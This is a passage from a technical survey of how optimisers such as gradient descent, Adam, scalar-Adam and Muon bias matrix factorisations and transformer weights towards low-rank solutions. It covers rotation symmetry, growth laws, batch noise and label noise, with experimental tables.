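### Which rules respect the symmetry

Suppose an optimiser applies a fixed function φ to each gradient entry. Rotating the row (x, 0) by an angle θ changes its first entry to x·cos θ. For the update to rotate with the gradient, φ must satisfy φ(x·cos θ) = φ(x)·cos θ for every x and θ, so φ can only multiply by a constant. Gradient descent is therefore the only rule of this kind that respects the rotation symmetry.

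Singh's structure theorem, adapted from earlier work on equivariant functions, covers every rule that uses only the current gradient. Such a rule respects the symmetry if and only if its update has the form

H(GGᵀ)·G,

where H may be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the inner products between the rows of G, which rotation leaves unchanged, so every rule of this form passes. Conversely, two gradients with the same GGᵀ are rotated copies of each other, so the update for one determines the update for the other. The update also can't have a part outside the span of G's rows. A reflection that flips only the outside directions leaves G as it is, but it would reverse that part of the update.

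If H applies the same function h to every singular value of the gradient, the update keeps the gradient's singular directions and changes each singular value σ to h(σ). For gradient descent h(σ) = ησ, and for Muon without momentum h(σ) = η. Singh calls this function the spectral schedule. It controls how quickly weak modes grow compared with strong ones, which the symmetry does not constrain.

For an optimiser that takes the steepest step under some norm, a quicker check is whether rotating a matrix from the right changes that norm. Such a rotation leaves the Frobenius norm (gradient descent) and the spectral norm (Muon) unchanged. It can change the largest absolute entry, the norm that goes with Adam and the sign methods, which falls from 5 to 4 when a rotation takes (5, 0) to (3, 4). An optimiser whose norm never changes under these rotations respects the symmetry, but some update rules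 that don't come from a norm respect it too.

In a product of three or more matrices, each middle factor can be rotated separately on its left and its right. The updates of gradient descent, momentum, Muon and scalar-Adam commute with both rotations. An update that scales whole rows commutes with rotations on the right but not on the left, so its solution can be independent of the coordinates at depth 2 but depend on them at depth 3.

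### One shared scale changes only the speed

Scalar-Adam is adaptive, yet it should end where gradient descent ends. Consider training with infinitely small steps in which all parameters share one scale a(t):

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)/a(t).

If we measure time by ζ, where dζ/dt = 1/a(t), then dθ/dζ = −∇L(θ), which is gradient flow. The parameters therefore follow the same path as under gradient flow, but at a different speed.

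The growth laws show why this protects the low-rank bias. At depth 2, two modes under a shared scale satisfy

dσ₁/dσ₂ = [σ₁(μ₁ − σ₁)/a] / [σ₂(μ₂ − σ₂)/a],

and a cancels. When the strong mode has reached a given strength, the weak one is exactly as far behind as it would be under gradient descent.

Singh's transfer theorem makes this precise for any loss. Rescaled time must go to infinity, as it does whenever a(t) stays bounded; otherwise training covers only the first part of the path. Results about the path or its end point, including the greedy low-rank results, then carry over from gradient flow, but results about training time don't. The theorem holds at any depth if all factors share the scale.

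Singh's result on momentum doesn't quite cover scalar-Adam as people would run it. The result holds only over a fixed stretch of training as the steps shrink, and it leaves out the running average in the denominator, for which Singh relies on experiments. An older experiment by Razin and Cohen points the same way. To save time when training tensor factorisations, they divided the learning rate by the root of a running average of squared gradient norms, and found no noticeable difference in the end result compared with a small fixed rate.

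### Nine optimisers on one sensing problem

Singh tested the classification on the 40×40, rank-3 sensing problem from the background section. Both factors are 40×40, so the model can represent a matrix of any rank, and their entries start with a standard deviation of 10⁻³. Each of the nine optimisers ran on the same three random seeds until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷, within 20,000 steps. Muon, Lion, RMSProp and signum (sign descent with momentum) needed a decaying learning rate to reach that loss.

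| Optimiser | Respects the rotation | Mean recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.4 |

Every run of a rotation-equivariant optimiser has a lower recovery error than any run of a coordinate-wise one, but the margin is small. The worst rotation-equivariant run has an error of 0.313 and the best coordinate-wise run has 0.337. Muon recovers the target almost exactly, so its effective rank of 2.95 is essentially the target's own, and Adam's is nearly five times that.

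For each optimiser, Singh reports the learning rate with the lowest recovery error, which can only be measured if the true matrix is known. This shows every method at its best, and the choice of rate matters a good deal for some of them. Gradient descent had an error of 0.113 at a rate of 0.003 but 0.437 at 0.03, worse than Lion, and it diverged at 0.1. So step size can weaken gradient descent's bias near the edge of stability, although it had little visible effect in the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues. Muon's error was 0.915 at its smallest rate. If Singh had picked the rate that fits the data in the fewest steps, Muon would have been put in the wrong group.

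Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. Raising the scale of the initial weights from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² increased gradient descent's error from 0.131 to 0.318, but Adam's only from 0.573 to 0.584. The growth laws predict this insensitivity to the initial scale.

With ten seeds and matrices from 64×64 to 256×256, gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon had lower mean errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. Gradient descent's error rose from 0.143 to 0.410 as the matrices grew, which Singh attributes to the fixed limit of 40,000 steps.

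### How much is due to the broken symmetry?

Adam differs from scalar-Adam in two ways. It breaks the rotation symmetry, and it gives different parameters very different step sizes. To vary the scaling smoothly, Singh used the denominator

(√v̂)ᵖ · s̄¹⁻ᵖ,

where s̄ is the root of the mean of v̂ over both factors. At p = 1 this is Adam and at p = 0 it is scalar-Adam. As p fell from 1 to 0 over five settings, the recovery error fell from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201, and the effective rank from 14.5 to 5.4. Momentum and everything else stayed the same, so the separate scales must be responsible. The gain was much smaller at larger steps, though. At a learning rate of 0.03 the error fell only from 0.581 to 0.493, and at 0.1 the trend was no longer consistent.

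A third, row-pooled rule separates the effect of broken symmetry from that of uneven scaling. It uses one scale per row of each factor, so rows still move at different speeds, but rotation doesn't change a row's length, so the symmetry survives. Its error was 0.461 and its effective rank was 9.0. The lower error closes 0.109 of the 0.369 gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, so Singh attributes about 30% of the gap in error to broken symmetry and the rest to uneven scaling. For effective rank, the share due to broken symmetry is about 60%. These percentages are rough because the row-pooled rule's error had a standard deviation of 0.106 across the three seeds, about as large as the improvement.

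Another of Singh's experiments rules out an unlucky choice of coordinates as the cause of the 30%. On twelve sensing problems, Adam ran from the original start and from four randomly rotated copies of it. Rotation changed the fitted matrix by 33% on average, although the fits matched the measurements either way. The recovery error hardly changed, at 0.544 without rotation and 0.537 with it. Random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so no basis can be better for Adam on average. The 30% seems to come from scaling entries separately, whatever the basis, presumably because this spreads each update over extra directions.

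*Matrix AdaGrad* (2026) offers a possible parallel in Adagrad. It compares a version with one scale per row and a version with one scale per column, on a matrix factorisation whose rows are user and item vectors. The row version predicted better, which the paper attributes to the match between scales and vectors. It says the order would flip if the vectors were columns. But the row version also respects rotations of those vectors, so the symmetry may be part of the explanation.

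### Hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral image records the brightness of each pixel at a hundred or more wavelengths. Singh turned four such images into matrices, with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength, and trained a factorisation with 48 columns per factor on a random subset of each matrix's entries. These matrices are only approximately low-rank, so there is no true rank-3 matrix to recover. The main measure is therefore the relative distance between a method's fitted matrix and gradient descent's at the same training loss.

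If Adam differed from gradient descent because it took large steps, the distance between them should shrink as the learning rate does. The table gives this distance in percent for the sparser of two sampling densities, averaged over four seeds. The second column compares gradient descent with itself at two learning rates.

| Scene | Gradient descent against itself | Scalar-Adam, rate 3×10⁻³ | Scalar-Adam, rate 10⁻⁶ | Adam, rate 3×10⁻³ | Adam, rate 10⁻⁶ |
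|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 0.004 | 23.0 | 0.059 | 36.2 | 17.8 |
| Indian Pines | 0.017 | 21.6 | 0.045 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| Pavia University | 0.009 | 5.2 | 0.004 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Salinas | 0.023 | 23.3 | 0.044 | 18.5 | 12.8 |

Scalar-Adam converges to gradient descent's matrix, as expected from the transfer theorem. As the learning rate shrinks, Adam's distance from that matrix levels off at hundreds to thousands of times the gap between two gradient descent runs, and in several cases it rises again at the smallest rates. Adam therefore approaches a different matrix even when the learning rate is small.

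The larger rate in the table, 3×10⁻³, is much closer to what people use. At that rate, scalar-Adam's solution is about as far from gradient descent's as Adam's is, and on Salinas it is further away. Sharing the scale restores gradient descent's solution only in the limit of small steps, and reaching that limit took scalar-Adam about 60,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 for gradient descent.

Adam's distance from gradient descent also doesn't determine which of the two has the higher rank or predicts better. At the smallest learning rate, Adam's effective rank on the sparser samples was 7.6 above gradient descent's on Salinas, less than one above it on Indian Pines, and 2.3 below it on Botswana. When Singh chose learning rates by training loss alone, gradient descent had the lower error on the unseen entries of Indian Pines and Pavia University (0.0151 against 0.0263, and 0.0087 against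 0.0151, on the sparser samples). When each method ran at the rate with the lowest error on unseen entries, the gap mostly disappeared or reversed, and Adam was ahead by 11% on the denser Salinas sample.

### Twins inside a transformer

An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by computing xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ represent the tokens and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. Applying the same rotation to W_Q and W_K leaves every score unchanged, so the head has the same symmetry as UVᵀ.

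Singh used it to build "twins", two copies of a network that compute the same function at the start but whose query and key weights differ by a rotation. Both train on the same data in the same order. The weights of a control pair differ only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷. This pair shows how much two copies can diverge from rounding errors alone.

The network was a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, learning addition modulo 47. After one step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by 0.4%, about ten thousand times more than the control pair's. After 1,500 steps, their outputs differed by 77% and the products W_QᵀW_K by 56%. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins matched to within rounding error. Under Muon, the twins diverged widely, but so did the control pair, which suggests numerical instability.

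Effective rank also differed. The heads start at full rank, so Singh measured the effective rank of the change in W_QᵀW_K during training, which was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. At equal training loss, Adam's was still 17.3, so the gap doesn't come from Adam being less far along in training. Each method used a usual default learning rate without tuning. Validation accuracy was about 40% for all of them, so the difference in rank came with no visible difference in generalisation.

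LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model efficiently, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank correction BA. For any rotation Q, the pair (BQ, QᵀA) gives the same correction. Since B starts at zero, rotating the factors changes only the initial A, so a run and its rotated copy start with the same correction. After the first update, the two corrections differed by 79% in relative distance under Adam, but agreed to about 15 decimal places under SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon. By the end of training, the two Adam corrections differed by 28% on a text task and 97% on modular addition. On the text task, their held-out losses were within 0.001 nats (natural-log units) of each other, so two different corrections performed about equally well.

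The split can matter when someone wants to average two trained models. Even after the heads were realigned, averaging the twins trained with Adam on text raised the loss by 0.052 nats, while averaging two networks from unrelated initialisations raised it by 1.72. When the twins shared their first 100 training steps, the increase was below 0.004. When Singh fine-tuned rotated copies of GPT-2-small, averaging them did not raise the loss.

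### Optimisers that break the pattern

Signum is the clearest exception among the coordinate-wise methods. In the 40×40 test, with a learning rate that decayed from 3×10⁻³ to zero over the run, its error was 0.445 for a run of 20,000 steps, 0.054 for 40,000 and 0.000 for 60,000. On larger matrices, 40,000 steps were enough for near-exact recovery in all ten seeds. A starting rate of 10⁻³ didn't work however long the decay.

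Singh tested whether the momentum becomes close to rank one, making its sign close to rank one too, but the data didn't support this explanation. Another explanation seems plausible. A sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving after they roughly fit the data, and this may gradually shrink modes that aren't needed for the fit. That would explain why signum needs both large steps and a long time. It also fits an odd result at a constant rate, where signum's loss stalled at 0.05 but its recovery error was only 0.009. No experiment has isolated this mechanism.

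Shampoo respects the symmetry but did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes, with an error of 0.918 against 0.741 at 256×256. Singh left its damping constant at 1 throughout, so tuning might help. Singh also built a rule meant to fail, which respects every rotation but speeds up weak modes. It multiplies the gradient of U by the damped inverse of VᵀV, and the gradient of V by the damped inverse of UᵀU. The rule's best error was 0.61, worse than Adam's, with an effective rank of 13.7.

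Respecting the symmetry therefore doesn't guarantee a low-rank solution. Singh adds that the comparison between Muon and gradient descent changes when the target isn't exactly low-rank.

### Why other studies find that Adam recovers low rank

Adam came close to the target's rank in Zhao's completion experiments but ended far above it in Singh's sensing test.

| | Zhao | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Task | completion, 100×100, rank 5 | sensing, 40×40, rank 3 |
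| Measurements per degree of freedom | 2.05 | 2 |
| Depth | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of initial weights | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Adam's effective rank | 6 | 14.4 |
| Adam's recovery error | about 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Gradient descent's recovery error | about 0.003 | 0.131 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring success differently. Zhao's Adam run nearly matches the target's effective rank, but its recovery error is about 60 times that of gradient descent. In Singh's sensing test, signum had a lower effective rank than Lion but a higher error, and Singh labels its solution "low-rank-but-wrong". Both studies find that Adam recovers the true matrix less accurately than gradient descent does.

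The remaining difference, 6 against 14.4, probably comes mostly from depth, since Zhao's Adam runs also failed at depth 2. Extra factors increase whatever differences the optimiser leaves between modes, even if those are smaller than the ones gradient descent leaves. In a rough calculation where every factor has strength 1 along a strong mode and 0.3 along a weak one, the weak mode of the product has strength 0.09 at depth 2 and 0.027 at depth 3. This explanation is an inference from how products grow, and neither study tested it directly.

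Adam can still generalise worse than SGD on deep matrix factorisation, as it did in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) when the training targets contained random noise. That is a different task, in which the noise itself pushes training towards certain solutions.

Initialisation probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used the same scale per weight and Adam's error in the sensing test hardly changed over a tenfold range. The learning rate is unlikely to explain it for the same reason. Momentum can't explain it by itself. Ravi and Sridhar found that Adam needs β₁ of about 0.7 or more to recover low-rank solutions, but Singh's Adam used 0.9 and still did slightly worse than RMSProp without momentum. If both findings are right, averaging the gradients before dividing is necessary in their setting but not sufficient at depth 2.

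The task may also matter. On the hyperspectral scenes, which are completion problems at depth 2, Adam's effective rank was often within one or two of gradient descent's, a far smaller gap than in the sensing test. Those runs also used real data, a rank cap of 48 and a larger starting scale, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. When Singh doubled the cap to 96 on the sparser Indian Pines sample, with learning rates chosen by training loss, Adam's effective rank rose from 27.7 to 58.3 and gradient descent's from 13.6 to 20.3. All of Singh's sensing runs have two factors and Zhao didn't try scalar-Adam, so we don't know whether sharing one scale would close the gap in error that remains at depth 3.

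## Muon: equal growth in every direction, and what small batches change

Muon recovered Singh's rank-3 matrix more accurately than any other optimiser, but in the 2×2 example its first step made the two modes exactly equal. Theory predicts equal growth for full-batch Muon. Small batches add noise to the gradient, which under some conditions restores the order in which gradient descent learns the modes.

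### Why every mode grows at the same speed

In the depth-2 model W = UV with balanced, aligned factors, each factor has strength √σ along a mode of strength σ. The gradient for either factor has singular value √σ·|μ − σ| along that mode, where μ is the mode's target strength. If two modes with targets 1 and 0.1 both start at σ = 10⁻⁶, their gradient singular values are about 0.001 and 0.0001, so gradient descent's update is ten times as large along the mode with the larger target. Muon keeps both directions but replaces both singular values with 1.

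The strength √σ of each factor therefore moves towards √μ at speed 1, whatever the size of the gradient. By the chain rule,

dσ/dt = 2√σ · sign(μ − σ).

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, prove this law for inputs whose covariance is the identity, leaving out the 2 by changing the unit of time. For a mode that starts at s, below its target, the solution is

σ(t) = (√s + t)² until σ = μ, and σ(t) = μ after that.

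This is the sign-descent law again, so weak modes finish first. Unlike sign descent, Muon follows it in any set of singular directions.

### A path that avoids the saddle points

Dragutinović and colleagues use this solution to describe the path of W from a start near zero. With targets 3, 2 and 1, Muon's three strengths reach (1, 1, 1) at time 1, (2, 2, 1) at time 1.41 and (3, 2, 1) at time 1.73. Gradient descent instead passes close to the saddle points (3, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0), and stays near each for a time proportional to 1/μ for the next mode. Its effective rank rises from 1 through 1.96 to 2.75, while Muon's falls from 3 through 2.87 to the same 2.75. A Muon run that stops early therefore has a higher effective rank than the target.

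The proof assumes alignment from the start, which random weights don't have. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies how alignment develops, using scaling arguments and experiments instead of full proofs. If the factors are wider than the target, the remaining difficulty is aligning them with each other. Their misalignment falls like (t/α)⁻⁴, where α is the scale of the initial weights, and reaches about 10⁻⁸ by time 100α.

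If the factors are too narrow to hold every mode, they must align with the target's strongest directions, which takes longer. The misalignment falls like (t/α) to the power −2(1 − 1/r), where r is the ratio of the last singular value that fits to the first that doesn't. By time 100α it is about 0.01 for r = 2 but still about 0.4 for r = 1.1. In both cases, smaller initial weights give earlier alignment, provided that the learning rate η is smaller too. If η exceeds α, the first step takes the weights to size η, which then replaces α in these estimates.

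The experiments of Rhee and colleagues match the growth law after alignment. On a 32×32 target with singular values 10, 5, 3.33 and so on, all the modes grew together, and the weakest finished first. With a constant learning rate, the modes then kept oscillating around their targets, and they settled only when the rate decayed. Dragutinović and colleagues saw the same oscillation and traced it to the orthogonalisation, which turns a small remaining error in a finished mode into a full-sized step. Adding momentum did not remove the oscillation.

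Gradient flow and Muon also preserve different quantities. For a model PQᵀ, gradient flow keeps PᵀP − QᵀQ constant throughout training, while Muon keeps √(PᵀP) − √(QᵀQ) constant once the factors are aligned. For one mode with factor strengths p and q, these are p² − q² and p − q, as for gradient descent and sign descent in diagonal products. Starting from p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 with target 1, gradient flow ends at 1.02 and 0.98, and Muon at 1.10 and 0.90, so Muon keeps more of the initial imbalance. As the initialisation shrinks, both differences vanish and both optimisers approach the balanced solution, in which the two factors are equally strong.

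Because Muon's conservation law holds only after alignment, imbalance could build up before then. Rhee and colleagues measured this imbalance in nine set-ups with different matrix shapes and versions of Muon. In eight of them, including all those that used the Newton–Schulz approximation, the imbalance shrank with the starting scale. The exception used mini-batches and a non-square target. The product still fitted the target, but one factor ended up systematically stronger than the other.

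### Attention heads learned together

Dragutinović and colleagues extend the argument to linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normalises attention scores. The model sees example pairs generated by a new linear rule and must apply the rule to one more input. Each head has one key vector and one query vector, and learns one principal direction of the inputs.

Under gradient flow, a head whose direction has variance λ takes off after a time of about 1/(λ²ε), where ε is the starting size of its weights. With ε = 0.01 and variances of 4 and 1, these times are about 6 and 100, so the second head has grown by only 7% when the first takes off. Under momentum-free Muon, the weights of both heads equal t until they reach their final size. For long sequences that size is λ^(−1/3), which is 0.63 for the first head and 1 for the second. The first head still finishes earlier, but only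 because its final weights are smaller, and until then the two heads are the same size.

The theorem assumes that the heads start aligned with the input directions and that the keys of all heads are in one matrix, as in most implementations. In simulations without the alignment assumption, the heads still grew together.

### How noise softens the sign

Everything so far uses the exact gradient over all the data. Suppose a small batch changes the push on a mode from a = μ − σ to a + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The gradient that reaches each factor is √σ·(a + ξ). Since √σ is positive, it doesn't affect the sign, and Muon moves the factor by sign(a + ξ). This is +1 when ξ > −a and −1 when ξ < −a, so the average move is

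P(ξ > −a) − P(ξ < −a) = erf(a / (τ√2)).

The error function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is nearly linear around zero, so when a is small compared with τ, the average move is about 0.8·a/τ, which is proportional to the gradient. The table gives the average move for a strong push of 1 and a weak push of 0.1.

| Noise τ | Strong push (a = 1) | Weak push (a = 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
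| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.080 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.0080 | 10 |

With no noise, Muon moves both modes at the same speed, even though one push is stronger. With strong noise, the mode with the stronger push moves ten times as fast as the other, as it would under gradient descent. Averaging over B examples divides τ by √B, so the batch size determines which row applies. Batch size does not change gradient descent's average step, because the noise has zero mean.

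Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of the loss. This keeps it large relative to the gradient until the end of training. All modes share the factor 1/τ, so it changes only the speed of the run, and for strong noise the law becomes, up to that common factor,

dσ/dt ∝ σ^(1−1/L)·(μ − σ).

Gradient descent has σ^(2−2/L) in place of σ^(1−1/L). Noise restores the dependence on the push, but it can't restore the other disadvantage of a small mode, because the small factors shrink the signal and the noise equally. For two modes with targets 1 and 0.1 that both start at 10⁻⁶, the table lists the weak mode's strength when the strong one reaches 0.5.

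| Rule | Weak mode |
|---|---|
| Full-batch Muon, depth 2 | 0.1 (finished) |
| Noisy Muon, depth 2 | 0.0075 |
| Noisy Muon, depth 3 | 0.0011 |
| Noisy Muon, depth 20 | 0.000007 |
| Gradient descent, depth 2 | 0.000004 |

Depth therefore strengthens the effect a great deal, and at depth 20 noisy Muon is nearly as selective as gradient descent at depth 2. Unlike gradient descent, noisy Muon gains little from a smaller initialisation. At depth 2, starting from 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ lowers the weak mode only from 0.0075 to 0.0074.

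The same calculation works for other symmetric noise, since the average move depends only on the noise's density near zero. Even with Cauchy noise, whose variance is infinite, the average move is proportional to the push when the push is small. It is less realistic to assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and acts on each mode separately, because real mini-batch noise has low rank and also disturbs the singular directions.

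### What happens in small models

Jacobs and Burkholz tested the prediction by reconstructing a 10×10 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 data points, without momentum. Full-batch Muon learned the five modes in parallel. With one example per step, it learned them one after another, much as gradient descent did. The delays between modes were longer than the depth-2 law allows, which Jacobs and Burkholz attributed to the lack of low-rank structure in their noise model. Muon still learned the modes one after another when they added momentum and changed the learning rate.

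That task has a unique solution, so batch size could change only the path to it. They studied the end point in diagonal networks, where each coefficient is a product of L numbers and Muon reduces to sign descent. For these networks, they prove that strong noise and a small balanced start lead to the exact fit with the smallest sum of |w|^(1+1/L). For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 at depth 2, that fit is (0.56, 2.22). Full-batch sign descent ends at (1.67, 1.67), and gradient descent ends near (0, 2.5). Noise thus moves the end point of sign descent about two thirds of the way to gradient descent's sparse solution. At depth 3, the end point with noise is (0.29, 2.35).

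The experiment used 40 data points and a target with 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero. At depth 20, full-batch sign descent fitted the data with a dense and badly wrong solution. Sign descent with one example per step and full-batch runs with injected Gaussian or Cauchy noise both recovered the sparse target. At depth 2, noise brought the solution closer to the target but did not recover it. A sparse diagonal matrix has low rank, so the batch size changed the rank of the solution here.

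Rhee and colleagues found a similar effect in a different set-up. When they estimated the gradient from four random measurements per step, the eight weakest of the 32 modes stalled over 1,000 steps. The average strength of those eight modes in one factor was 0.05, compared with 0.61 with exact gradients. Momentum of 0.9 removed the effect and raised the average to 0.70, whereas Jacobs and Burkholz still saw sequential learning with momentum.

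The amount of gradient noise may explain the difference. If the gradient changes slowly, averaging with β = 0.9 reduces the noise variance 19-fold, so momentum acts like a batch 19 times as large. Batches of four and one then behave like batches of 76 and 19. The tasks and matrix sizes also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Small batches don't always lead to low rank. In one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, training with momentum-free Muon on mini-batches still ended at a much higher effective rank than training with SGD. *Spectral Lens* (2026) suggests why noise could even raise the rank. A small batch adds many weak singular directions of pure noise to the gradient, and Muon gives them the same weight as the directions that carry signal. The one-mode calculation leaves this out because it follows only the average step. If the noise directions change at random,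 their contributions partly cancel over many steps, but a large learning rate leaves less time for this.

### Batch size and rank in transformers

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained real networks with Muon. One was the image transformer DeiT-small, trained on ImageNet with batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at all three learning rates. The effective rank of QᵀK, the product of query and key weights that determines the attention scores, rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest.

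The effect was far smaller in a 162-million-parameter language model trained on 3.2 billion tokens. The table gives the sum of the effective ranks of all its linear layers and its validation accuracy, averaged over three seeds. The learning rate was either fixed or proportional to the batch size.

| Batch size | Rank sum, fixed rate | Rank sum, scaled rate | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, scaled rate |
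|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

The rise from the smallest batch to the largest is 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and 0.3% with a scaled one. Both are larger than the variation between seeds, but probably too small to matter much for what the model does. With the scaled rate, accuracy barely changed.

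The number of updates, as well as noise, could explain the difference. The token budget was fixed, so the run with batches of 1,024 made about 6,100 updates and the run with batches of 256 made about 24,400. Random initial weights have a high effective rank, and a network trained with fewer updates may stay closer to them. Scaling the learning rate only roughly compensates for this. A cleaner test would add noise to the gradient while keeping the batch and the number of updates the same, as the diagonal-network experiment did.

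### Sign descent, Adam and the limits of full-batch theory

Similar smoothing was already known for sign descent. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives an average step with the same error function and divides training into three phases by the ratio of gradient to noise. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) shows that actual mini-batch noise also produces the smoothing in a Gaussian regression problem, for batches of two or more.

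*Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in linear regression with many parameters, sign descent on average follows the gradient with each coordinate divided by the standard deviation of its input. Noise is larger where inputs are larger, so the smoothing makes the step depend on the error again but still cancels the scale of the inputs. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, noise in the proportion 1 to 2 would send sign descent back to (1.67, 1.67). Reaching the sparser end point of (0.56, 2.22) requires equal noise in both coordinates.

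The theory is less complete for Adam. Zhao's approximate equation contains a version of the smoothing, because noise moves each entry's update from sign descent towards gradient descent. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that larger batches increase the average step of sign descent, and probably of Adam, while SGD's average step stays the same. Adam should therefore behave more like gradient descent at small batches. It would still depend on the coordinates, because each entry has its own scale. Jacobs and Burkholz measured the ranks of their transformers only under Muon, so this remains a prediction for Adam.

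The growth laws of Sabanayagam and Lucey use full-batch gradients. When batches are small, they probably overstate how differently Muon and gradient descent treat weak modes, especially in deep products. Momentum and large batches move training back towards the full-batch laws. The pattern is similar in classification. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) constructs a dataset on which momentum-free steepest descent, the family that includes sign descent and simplified Muon, converges to a fundamentally different solution with one example per step than with the full batch. With momentum, the mini-batch solution gets closer to the full-batch one as β approaches 1 or the batch grows.

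## Label noise and weight decay: other sources of low rank

The biases described so far depend on the path that training takes to fit the data. Gradient noise and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keep acting after the model fits. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes low rank that appears throughout training from low rank that the training objective imposes at convergence. Practical runs usually have both noise and decay, so a network can end up with low rank for reasons that have little to do with its optimiser's path.

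### How noise moves a model that already fits

Label noise means adding a fresh random number ξ to each target every time the model sees it. Its effect shows up in the smallest possible factorisation, fitting a number y with a product ab. Let r = ab − y − ξ be the error including the noise. One step of SGD on ½r² replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra. Squaring both and subtracting gives, exactly,

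a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)·(a² − b²).

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant because the η² term vanishes for infinitely small steps. With finite steps and no noise, r soon reaches zero and the imbalance stops changing. Label noise with standard deviation τ keeps r from settling at zero, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about η²τ² at every step. At η = 0.01 and τ = 1, it falls by a factor of e in about 10,000 steps. Meanwhile ab stays near y, so the parameters move along the curve of exact fits towards the point where a = b.

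That point is also the flattest on the curve. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how steeply the loss rises around a point, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. At an exact fit the trace here is a² + b², which for a fixed product ab is smallest at a = b. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* recounts earlier proofs that, far more generally, SGD with label noise and small steps drifts along the set of exact fits towards a smaller trace, over roughly 1/η² steps, and that momentum doesn't change where the drift leads.

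Ordinary mini-batch noise has a weaker effect in this kind of regression. Each example's gradient is proportional to its own error, so the noise dies out as the model fits the training data.

### Flat solutions and the nuclear norm

With a squared loss averaged over n measurements, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is 2/n times the sum of the squared gradient norms of the model's n outputs. For a d×d matrix W = UVᵀ and random Gaussian measurements, this is about 2d·(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), with Frobenius norms. Many pairs of factors give the same W, and the smallest ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² among them is twice the nuclear norm of W. The flattest exact fit, meaning the one with the smallest trace, is therefore close to the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

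Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend this to every depth from 2 upwards. They assume that the measurements preserve the squared size of every rank-1 matrix to within a fraction δ (restricted isometry). The smallest possible trace for a given W is then nearly proportional to a power of its nuclear norm, and the flattest fit has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum, or 22% above it for δ = 0.1. Greater depth doesn't strengthen this preference for a small nuclear norm, though it does strengthen the low-rank bias of gradient descent's path.

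The condition holds for enough random measurements but not for matrix completion, because a rank-1 matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved gives only zero measurements. Gatmiry and colleagues show how different the result can be without the condition, using a single measurement, the sum of the diagonal entries of W. For a symmetric W with nonnegative eigenvalues, the trace of the Hessian then penalises the sum of σ^(2−2/L). At depth 2 this is the nuclear norm, but at great depth it approaches the squared Frobenius norm, which does not favour low rank.

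Their experiment used 600 random measurements of a 60×60 matrix of rank 3, which is 1.7 times the matrix's 351 degrees of freedom. The model was a product of 2, 3, 5 or 10 factors, trained on batches of 50 measurements. SGD with label noise ended near the smallest nuclear norm, and its test loss dropped sharply. SGD without label noise fitted the data equally well but had a much larger test loss. The fit with the smallest Frobenius norm, which gradient descent from zero reaches with a single factor, would leave an expected 83% of the target's squared Frobenius norm unrecovered.

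### Adam's measure of sharpness

Adam changes the direction of the drift. Near an exact fit, the gradient of a parameter is almost pure noise, and with label noise its variance is proportional to the parameter's diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ in the Hessian. Adam's running average of squared gradients settles at that variance, so Adam divides the parameter's step by something proportional to √Hᵢᵢ. The pull that would lower Hᵢᵢ under SGD gets the same division, and the gradient of Hᵢᵢ divided by √Hᵢᵢ is the gradient of 2√Hᵢᵢ. Adam therefore lowers

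√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + √H₃₃ + …,

the trace of the square root of the Hessian's diagonal.

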